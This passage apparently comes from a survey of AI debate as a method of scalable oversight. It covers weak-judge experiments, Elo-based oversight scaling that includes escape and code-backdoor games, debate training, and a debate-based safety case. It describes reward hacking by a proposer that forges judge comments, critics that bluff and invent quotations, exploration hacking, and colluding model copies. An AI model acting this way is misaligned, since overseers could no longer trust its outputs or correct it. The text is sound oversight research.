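*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, summarises the May 2026 study, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports in full. The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program could check every answer, so they knew which verdicts were right.

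In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model wrote an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and was told it would lose if it objected to a correct one. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the answer it had chosen, so no model was assigned a false answer to defend. In both conditions, the judge saw the whole problem and the answer, unlike the judges in the story experiments.

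The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by accepting everything. For wrong answers, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

where hits are wrong answers the judge rejects, misses are wrong answers it accepts, and false alarms are right answers it rejects. A second F1 score measures in the same way how well the judge recognises right answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 80% accurate. Its F1 scores are 0.89 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

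| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
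| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. In the first three pairs, false acceptance fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points of all verdicts. The fall is larger as a share of the wrong answers alone. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's answers were wrong, so its judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong answers after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. For the Claude pair, the judge accepted about 70% of the wrong answers after a consultancy and still accepted about 47% after a debate.

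Part of the gain comes from how badly consultancy did. When the Claude judge saw only the answer, with nobody defending it, it accepted wrong answers in 16.0% of its verdicts, slightly less often than after a debate. But it also rejected right answers in another 21.0%, which debate cut to 0.8%.

The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. The first Qwen judge was instructed to distrust the proposer and to look for a failing case on its own. With simpler instructions, it did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, so debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers consider the lower figure more reliable.

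### When the critique helps

Every critic model was better at judging answers than at producing them, including in the two pairs where debate failed. Elasky and colleagues conclude that two other conditions matter: the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

They compare the critic and the judge by macro-F1, but the critic's and judge's error rates show nearly the same pattern. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, first when it saw only the answer and then when it also saw one critique.

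| Proposer and critic | Critic's errors | Judge's errors alone | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 11% | 22% | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 24% | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 98% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20% | 17% | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 24% | 25% | 61% → 25% |

In one example, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, from n points so that a certain total came to s. The program rejected s as too small only if s was below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples supplied with the problem, added a trivial one, and accepted the program. After a critic explained the true minimum, the judge worked through the case n = 3, s = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

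In another problem, the program printed 4 for n = 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input, but the gpt-oss judge dismissed the objection with 99% confidence. The judge wrote in a table of checks that the program handled n = 0 separately, although no line of the program did so.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger. When the researchers replaced the first Qwen judge with a model as strong as the critic, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the new judge did almost as well without a critic.

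The scores alone cannot establish the second condition. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after a critique was within three points of the critic's own, so a judge that simply copied the critic's verdict would have scored about the same. Checking matters more when the critic may be dishonest, but the experiment gave these critics no incentive to be. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects from each other or from the models' general ability. Another language model estimated how often judges checked, and no human reviewed its ratings.

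### One message or several

The researchers also removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with only the answer and the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same and macro-F1 did not measurably change. Excluding the original answer, these shorter debates cost about a quarter to half as much as the full ones.

Extra text alone does not explain why the critic's message helped the judge. In the two Qwen pairs, the researchers added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer. This made no significant difference with the larger judge and lowered the smaller judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. Two consultants that choose their answers freely can both defend wrong ones. In the earlier experiment, the separate consultants had to defend opposite answers, so the judge always heard a case against the wrong one.

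A contest program is short, and one well-chosen input can show that it fails. A large pull request may need more exchanges. In the code-review example, the debate reached the library version only after several replies. A judge would need those replies unless they could run the disputed function in the production environment, in which case the first objection would be enough. The study therefore does not rule out a benefit from rebuttals in disputes that need more narrowing. Rebuttals might also be useful during training, which the researchers did not test.

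### An audit before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before using debate on a new kind of task:

1. Collect a small sample of answers already known to be right or wrong.
2. Have the judge classify them alone, and have the critic say whether it agrees with each one.
3. Compare their macro-F1 scores. If the critic is no better, debate is unlikely to help.
4. Run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only repeats them.

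The sample is easy to get for contest problems but much harder to get for a research plan, because experts may not know whether an answer is right. Developers most need help with oversight on this kind of work. The researchers hope that critics can also expose hidden assumptions in it, but they tested only tasks that a program could check. All their judges were models, so a human judge would need a separate audit. The rule has been shown to fit only five pairs of models so far, and training could change how well a pair meets the conditions.

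### What invented flaws cost

The critics sometimes objected to correct answers, in 0.8% to 1.7% of all debates on the grid puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of all debates on code. The researchers suggest that a mistaken account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to someone who isn't running it. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace.

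Despite these objections, the model judges rejected right answers slightly less often after debate than after consultancy in all five pairs. However, these critics could agree with an answer, whereas a critic in most theoretical protocols has to attack every answer, including the right ones.

False alarms also take up a human judge's time, and they make up a larger share of the objections as the proposer improves. The larger Qwen critic objected to about 73% of wrong answers and just under 5% of right ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 pull requests were faulty, it would object to about 36 faulty requests and 45 sound ones. If only ten were faulty, those numbers would be about seven and 47. A judge who finds that most objections are false may stop checking them carefully.

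McAleese and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to generate 28 critiques of each answer and choose one using a predicted quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each additional claim. With a smaller bonus, the chosen critiques include fewer invented bugs but also fewer real ones. The researchers do not know which setting is best for training, because finding out would require a separate training run for each.

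The second remedy was to let contractors edit CriticGPT's critiques before anyone used them, and they often deleted some of the comments. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques contractors wrote alone. This also depends on people who can recognise an invented bug.

Critics can make a claim easier to check by giving the judge something definite to test. Suppose a pull request changes how an online shop calculates refunds. One critic writes that the new function looks fragile and may mishandle unusual orders. The judge could spend an hour reading the function, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the critic was mistaken. Another critic writes that if a customer buys two £10 items and returns one, the function refunds £20. The judge can run that case in a minute. If the function refunds £10,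 the objection is false, and if it refunds £20, the judge knows that the function is wrong without having read it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore recommends rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test, rather than for any disagreement. But a failing input is useful only if the judge knows what the result should have been, and some flaws are hard to reduce to one input. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines of a program, which may be hard to locate or explain. The gap measured by Saunders and colleagues suggests that a critic may also have good reason to suspect a bug without being able to produce an input that triggers it. A judge who ignored every objection without a failing input would miss those warnings.

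## Experiments with weaker models as judges

In many of the larger debate experiments, a weaker language model judges a debate between stronger models. As in the 2026 study of single critiques, no person takes part. Model judges are cheap and fast. Khan and colleagues collected fewer than a thousand human judgments in their final test, whereas Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million calls to language models for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the judge is, and can rerun an experiment many times with a single change.

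Model judges may not judge as people do, though. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which makes judging a debate less familiar to the models. If so, experiments may understate how useful debate could be. Their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in other formats. Judges from Google's Gemini family also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text like their own. People probably have different biases. In the NeurIPS 2026 study, debates made human judges more accurate but did little for most model judges.

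### Nine tasks and four judges

Earlier experiments had mostly weakened the judge by hiding a story from it. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether debate also helps a judge that is less capable than the debaters, with Gemini Pro 1.5 arguing both sides. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and every question had one right and one wrong answer. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a relevant text. In five others, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth used questions with images.

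On the text tasks, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with a judge answering alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, text hidden from judge | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
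| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The weakest judge probably could not follow the arguments well enough to benefit from them. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments could add little. Where debate helped judges who could not see the text, they did even better when they were allowed to read it.

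Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking judges to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' own reasoning led them to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. This seems to conflict with the May 2026 finding that debate helped judges that checked the critic's claims, but those judges were much stronger models, so their own checks were probably more useful.

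The researchers also compared debaters of different strengths. Arguing for the right answer was easier for all the debaters, and stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate. This gain in accuracy was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' experiment with stories.

### When the system chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also examined what happens when the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway, by selecting the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. The model's own answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

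In this version of consultancy, judges usually accepted the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the debate version, an opponent argued for the other answer, and judges accepted the system's answer less often. They caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. On questions with a hidden text, consultancy gave higher overall accuracy because the system was usually right.

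Judges also found it harder to reject a wrong answer that the consultant would have chosen itself than one the experimenters had assigned. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a system makes its own mistakes on harder questions, while experimenters also assign wrong answers to easy ones. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore overstate how well judges would catch the mistakes a system makes in ordinary use.

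### Measuring the reward for honesty

A judge can score well on accuracy just by trusting a system that is usually right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a measure that does not depend on how often the system is right. This measure, the agent score difference, is the reward a system gets for arguing for the true answer minus the reward it gets for arguing for the false one. The reward depends on the probability the judge gives to the system's answer after hearing its case. If the judge is equally convinced either way, the system gains nothing by being honest.

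In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, verdicts can serve as a rough substitute for the judge's probabilities. Consultants won 84% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 63% when arguing for the wrong one, a difference of 21 percentage points. For debaters, the figures were 70% and 30%, a difference of about 40 points. By this measure, debate rewarded honesty about twice as much as consultancy did.

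Measuring how much a protocol rewards honesty requires questions with known answers and a system that argues well for both sides. Kenton and colleagues suspect that honesty training has made their models poor liars, which could make a protocol appear to reward honesty more than it would with a skilled liar.

### Rating the gap between judge and debaters

Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the supervised system moves further ahead of its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They expressed ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer has a rating of G and the system it oversees has a rating of H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

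p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, while a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11.

The researchers took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They had 14 models play four games and gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the system being overseen. In debate, the overseer is the judge and wins by choosing the right answer. In the other three games, the overseers are villagers looking for a hidden killer, a reviewer looking for a backdoor in a program, and a monitor trying to stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story. The researchers fitted lines to the ratings to estimate how skill in each role grows with general ability.

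The researchers used these lines to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed across a gap of 400 general points. Their estimates allow for a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check in the chain has to succeed, and they chose the number of checks that gave the best overall chance of success.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
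|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Escape story | 9.4% |

Debate's lead comes almost entirely from its rules. Random play almost never wins the other games, but a judge that picks a side at random in debate is right half the time, so debate did only 1.7 points better than chance. The estimates generally fall as the gap grows, and the estimate for debate levels off at about 50%.

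The 400-point gap is also larger than any gap between the models tested. Their general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a difference of 274 points, so the estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and the models argued dishonestly because their prompts told them to.

Judges improved with general ability on three of the four datasets, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues expected the latter because debaters argue against each other. By contrast, stronger models did better at getting backdoors past reviewers, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. If the pattern for debate holds for larger gaps in ability, a judge's own ability matters more than the debaters' persuasiveness.

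### Letting the two sides agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented at a conference in July 2026, replace the contest with a joint search for the truth. Neither side has to keep defending an answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Two strong models answer a question separately.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends.
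3. Each updates its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer throughout. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both weak by 2026 standards. The table shows how often the final answer was right, averaged over the two judges and three sets of questions.

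| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and questions. But always accepting the better model's first answer would have done slightly better, if the judge had known which model that was. The researchers repeated the comparison on samples in which each model was right about half the time, so favouring one model would not have helped. Disagreement resolution was still right about 59% of the time, which suggests that the discussion itself helped, while debate was right about 42% of the time.

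The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on the wrong answer in about six out of ten cases, even though one of them had started with the right one.

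The method assumes that both models are honest. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement resolution is more vulnerable to a dishonest model than debate is, though they argue that the two are similarly vulnerable. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its turns. A dishonest partner that never changed its answer would probably have persuaded GPT-4o most of the time, and the judge would then have seen two models in agreement. In a debate, the honest side keeps objecting until the end, so the judge at least sees the argument against the false answer. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward for debaters because of a similar risk.

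### Why the results differ

Much of the difference in results comes from whether the debaters have information the judge lacks. Quotations from a text the judge can't see help even a fairly weak judge, but when nothing is hidden, judges do little or no better with debate than when answering alone. A 2026 research note on auditing research code also found little or no gain from debate over a judge working alone.

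The results for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 show that how well debate works depends on the judge's ability. Elasky and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain ability level. Jiang and colleagues saw a related pattern with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but with stronger judges, debate was ahead by about three points.

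Results also depend on whether either side is right. Kenton and colleagues gave one debater the right answer in every debate, and Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that one of the two models had answered correctly. In a study of coding and reasoning problems, Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own positions, so both could be wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did at least as well when they saw only the proposed answers. When both answers were wrong, judges tended to endorse a plausible one, and reading the debate made this more likely.

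Finally, a judge may fail even when the honest debater finds the flaw. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about simple logic puzzles, such as working out from a list of rules whether an animal called Fae is a herbivore. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these, although the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. A careful person could probably have checked the disputed step, so the experiments may understate how well debate would work with human judges on such questions. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited it, which could mislead a person just as easily.

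## Using the judge's verdict to train the systems

In most of the experiments described so far, the verdict did not affect how the debaters behaved afterward. The 2018 proposal instead uses the verdict as a reward, which gradually changes how the systems answer over thousands of debates.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, describes a training setup in which a proposer answers a question, a critic replies, and a language-model judge votes eight times on whether the answer is right. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

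Reinforcement learning then compares different replies in the same situation. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of one answer, which earn rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, so training makes critiques like the first more likely and critiques like the last less likely. The reward doesn't show whether the first critique found a real error or only sounded more confident.

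In self-play, one model acts as both proposer and critic under different prompts. To train a particular turn, the DeepMind team kept the earlier turns fixed, generated several versions of that turn, and updated the model using only the rewards for those versions. About half of each batch trained the model as proposer and the rest as critic. As the proposer improves, the critic faces better answers.

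### Why training may end somewhere else

Training moves each side a small step towards whatever does better against the current opponent, which is also changing. It doesn't look for an equilibrium directly. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock teaches the other to play paper, which teaches the first to play scissors. They can continue like this indefinitely, even though the game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random.

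The win rate can stay steady while both sides improve at the same speed. To check whether training had settled, the DeepMind team therefore matched saved versions of the proposer and critic against slightly earlier and later opponents. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the team saw no clear cycles.

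This suggests that training had roughly settled, but it can't rule out a better strategy that neither side tried. Training can reinforce only the arguments a critic makes, so it can't reinforce one that would expose a lie if the critic never makes it. Usually the critic would miss such an argument because it is hard to find. A capable model might also avoid it on purpose to keep training from changing its behaviour, which researchers call exploration hacking.

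Reaching an equilibrium also helps only if the debaters are playing one of the games the theorems describe, in which the judge decides the final claim correctly. If a real judge is impressed by long critiques, writing them may be the debaters' best strategy.

### Early training experiments

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training debaters made a judge more accurate. A 2023 attempt by Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had found no significant gain. Both used questions about long stories and assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time. The 2024 experiment generated debates by self-play and trained the model to prefer the more successful arguments. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but not when consultants were trained to persuade them. Because the experimenters chose which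 answer each debater defended, the result doesn't show whether training would lead a system to choose the right answer itself.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained the judge as well. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. A larger model learned two roles, writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept and writing wrong solutions that would fool it. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the solutions written to help, but worse at checking those written to deceive. Training the verifier requires known answers, so the method doesn't directly cover questions whose answers nobody knows.

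### Mathematics with a weaker judge

The DeepMind experiment of 2026 used known answers only to measure the results. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

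The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's ratings replace human ones. Here the judge saw only the proposer's solution. In the debate condition, it also saw one critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words. A third model learned directly from the known answers, to show roughly how good the results could get.

| Training signal | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
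|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but note that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to all fail.

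The two-point difference matters less than what happened after the peak. Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns more reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is calculated. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who didn't already know the correct answers couldn't tell when the baseline's accuracy had peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

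The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

True positives (TP) are right answers that the judge accepts, false positives (FP) are wrong answers it accepts, true negatives (TN) are wrong answers it rejects, and false negatives (FN) are right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

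Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right. At first the judge accepts 650 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.63. After the proposer learns to sound convincing, the judge accepts 695 right answers and 270 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.75 to about 0.97 even though the answers haven't improved, and the MCC drops to 0.23. In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

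The baseline proposer's main trick was to write comments in its solution that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The trained proposer in the debates didn't write fake comments, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

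Tricks of this kind may carry over easily from one problem to others. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the rewards came from a judge than when they were based on known answers. The researchers attribute this to the judge's weaknesses being similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. A model could therefore learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and use it successfully on many others.

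### What the critics learned

The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer text. Word limits stopped this, but they also prevented the critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

Even with a limit, critics didn't become impartial reviewers. The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. By the end it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded only when the judge voted against the proposer. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also complained about ambiguous wording in the problems. A critic prompted to attack learned the same behaviour.

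The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffing, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Adding a turn for the proposer to reply had brought no benefit with the stronger judge, but it made the weaker judge more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger one. However, the proposer's replies filled up with capital letters and accusations.

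This result is weaker than Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018, when they suggested that both debaters might learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Here the proposer's opening answers improved, but the arguments around them became more misleading. That may be acceptable to developers who use only the opening answer, but not to anyone who reads the critique to decide whether to trust the answer.

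The DeepMind paper describes concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in 2026 that had less favourable results. They trained a version of Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems, also with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections, and reward hacking got worse. The model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The DeepMind team thinks the easy problems made this limit necessary and left the critic little to learn. The two experiments also differed in the models, the amount of each model that training could change, and other details, so nobody knows which difference explains the results.

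Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, fixed critics did about as well as the baseline or worse, so the team concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. But Gould and colleagues (2026) found that training both sides added little beyond the benefit of having a critic. They imitated training by generating several responses and picking the best, without updating any models, so their critics couldn't adapt over thousands of steps as trained ones can.

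Simpler methods of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Rewarding critics for true objections

If the correct answers are known, a developer could reward the critic for being right rather than for winning. The DeepMind team tested two versions of this with a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong learned reasonably well. A critic rewarded when the judge reached the true verdict improved only slowly. This second critic could often tell whether a solution was wrong but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or the judge stuck to its first impression.

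The rules made this harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution can contain a mistake and still get the right answer, so a judge who accepted the critic's objection might still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. Recursive debate avoids this problem because the judge's ruling on the claim they check decides the outcome.

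*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, adds a check on the critic. One model, the verifier, reads a proof, lists any flaws it finds and gives the proof a score. The added check, called meta-verification, tests whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. A verifier rewarded only for the right score could learn to give bad proofs low marks for invented reasons, and meta-verification removes much of the reward for doing so. DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and criticises its own work before submitting it.

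The method produced a strong theorem prover, but it doesn't test debate's central claim that a limited judge can check a stronger system. Mathematical experts had scored the first proofs, so the verifier learned from people who could judge the task. And if nobody can tell whether a listed flaw is real, the extra check only adds another judgment that has to be trusted. An expert can usually tell when the flaw is in a proof, but a critique of a research plan may be much harder to check.

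### Two copies of one model

Because both debaters in self-play are the same model, they might cooperate against the judge. The proposer could give a false answer, and the critic could raise only weak objections.

The usual answer is that the reward is zero-sum, so a critic earns more by exposing the lie than by letting it pass. Whenever a critic happens to expose one, training makes it more likely to do so again, so the cooperation should break down.

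However, the two copies' rewards add up to exactly 1 in each debate, so a model that cared about their combined reward would lose nothing by cooperating. The pressure to compete comes from the training procedure, which compares different versions of one turn and does not count the other side's reward. That pressure exists only if some versions of the critic's turn expose the lie. If the false answer served a goal that both copies had, the critic might always hold back the decisive objection, and training would have nothing to reinforce. Identical copies might not need to communicate to do this, since each could predict what the other would do.

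A zero-sum reward removes the debaters' incentive to cooperate within the game, but they may still have an incentive from outside it. If they collude for that reason, both are exploration hacking at once. Using a different model as the critic would make a shared goal less likely, but one side might then be stronger than the other.

In the closest experiment, the DeepMind team told the proposer to give wrong answers. In one run with the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. At first the proposer followed the instruction, though it sometimes revealed it with comments such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, the proposer stopped following the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in debates with ordinary prompts. The critic kept inventing errors, which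 made the judge less reliable.

This shows that rewards can override an instruction to cooperate in deceiving the judge. But training without any critic also overrode the proposer's instruction, so competition between the copies may not have been the reason. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to override than a goal that a model acquired in training and has reason to hide. The researchers call the test relatively mild and leave the harder case for later work.

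### From training to a claim about safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at UK AISI, outlines one for a system that is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

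The company uses two copies. One gives developers advice but can't run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection, where a 12-hour session replaces one to two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

The argument has four premises:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
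2. In every such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of mistakes below a second limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The premise about reaching an equilibrium depends mainly on exploration. A developer would need evidence that the system isn't giving up large rewards by avoiding certain arguments. One proposed test freezes the proposer and trains the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the earlier training probably hadn't missed a much better attack. Another test has a trusted model attempt a task many times and select the best attempt, to estimate how much a more thorough search should gain. According to the sketch, nobody knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind. Its reason for optimism is that the question is well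 defined, because a developer can measure missed reward without first defining or detecting a hidden motive. But the test with a frozen proposer could fail if the critic also holds back strong attacks, since further training would again have none to reinforce.

The sketch's premise that equilibrium play is mostly honest depends on good human answers to the final claims and on prover-estimator debate, whose main theorem other researchers have since corrected. If a question has no stable argument, the system is expected to return no answer.

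The sketch also allows a model to stand in for human judges if its answers are reliable enough. Some substitution is probably unavoidable because training requires so many verdicts, and models supplied the rewards in all the debate-training experiments above. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* raises doubts about using models this way, because most of its model judges gained little from debate.

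The system needs continued training because it will meet new situations in use, and because it might behave well in training just to avoid being changed. The sketch therefore subjects every answer and action to debate and updates the system at regular intervals. A system that started to behave worse would begin to lose debates, and the next update would correct it.

### Why single errors must be tolerable

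A correction after the next update is useful only if the damage done before it is small. The sketch takes its definition of such low-stakes settings from Christiano. Let D be the most harm that a single decision can do and k the number of decisions between updates. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

D × k × √T.

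The average loss per decision is therefore at most proportional to D × k / √T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Ignoring constant factors, if D is 1 and k is 100, the limit on the average is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. If one decision could destroy everything of value, D would be so large that the limit would be too high to be useful.

The same restriction follows from the premise about honesty, which limits how many answers are wrong but not which ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, about ten of 10,000 outputs would be wrong. Ten bad suggestions for organising a program would do little harm, but a dishonest system could save its ten lies for the questions that matter most. A developer therefore couldn't use this argument for a system that controls weapons, or for one that could escape its data centre through a single successful action.

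Isolation and frequent resets make the research setting less dangerous by limiting what the system can do and how far it can coordinate its actions. A debater far more capable than people might win by means other than arguing, such as interfering with the computers that run the debate. The sketch assumes that the system isn't extremely superhuman, which excludes this possibility.

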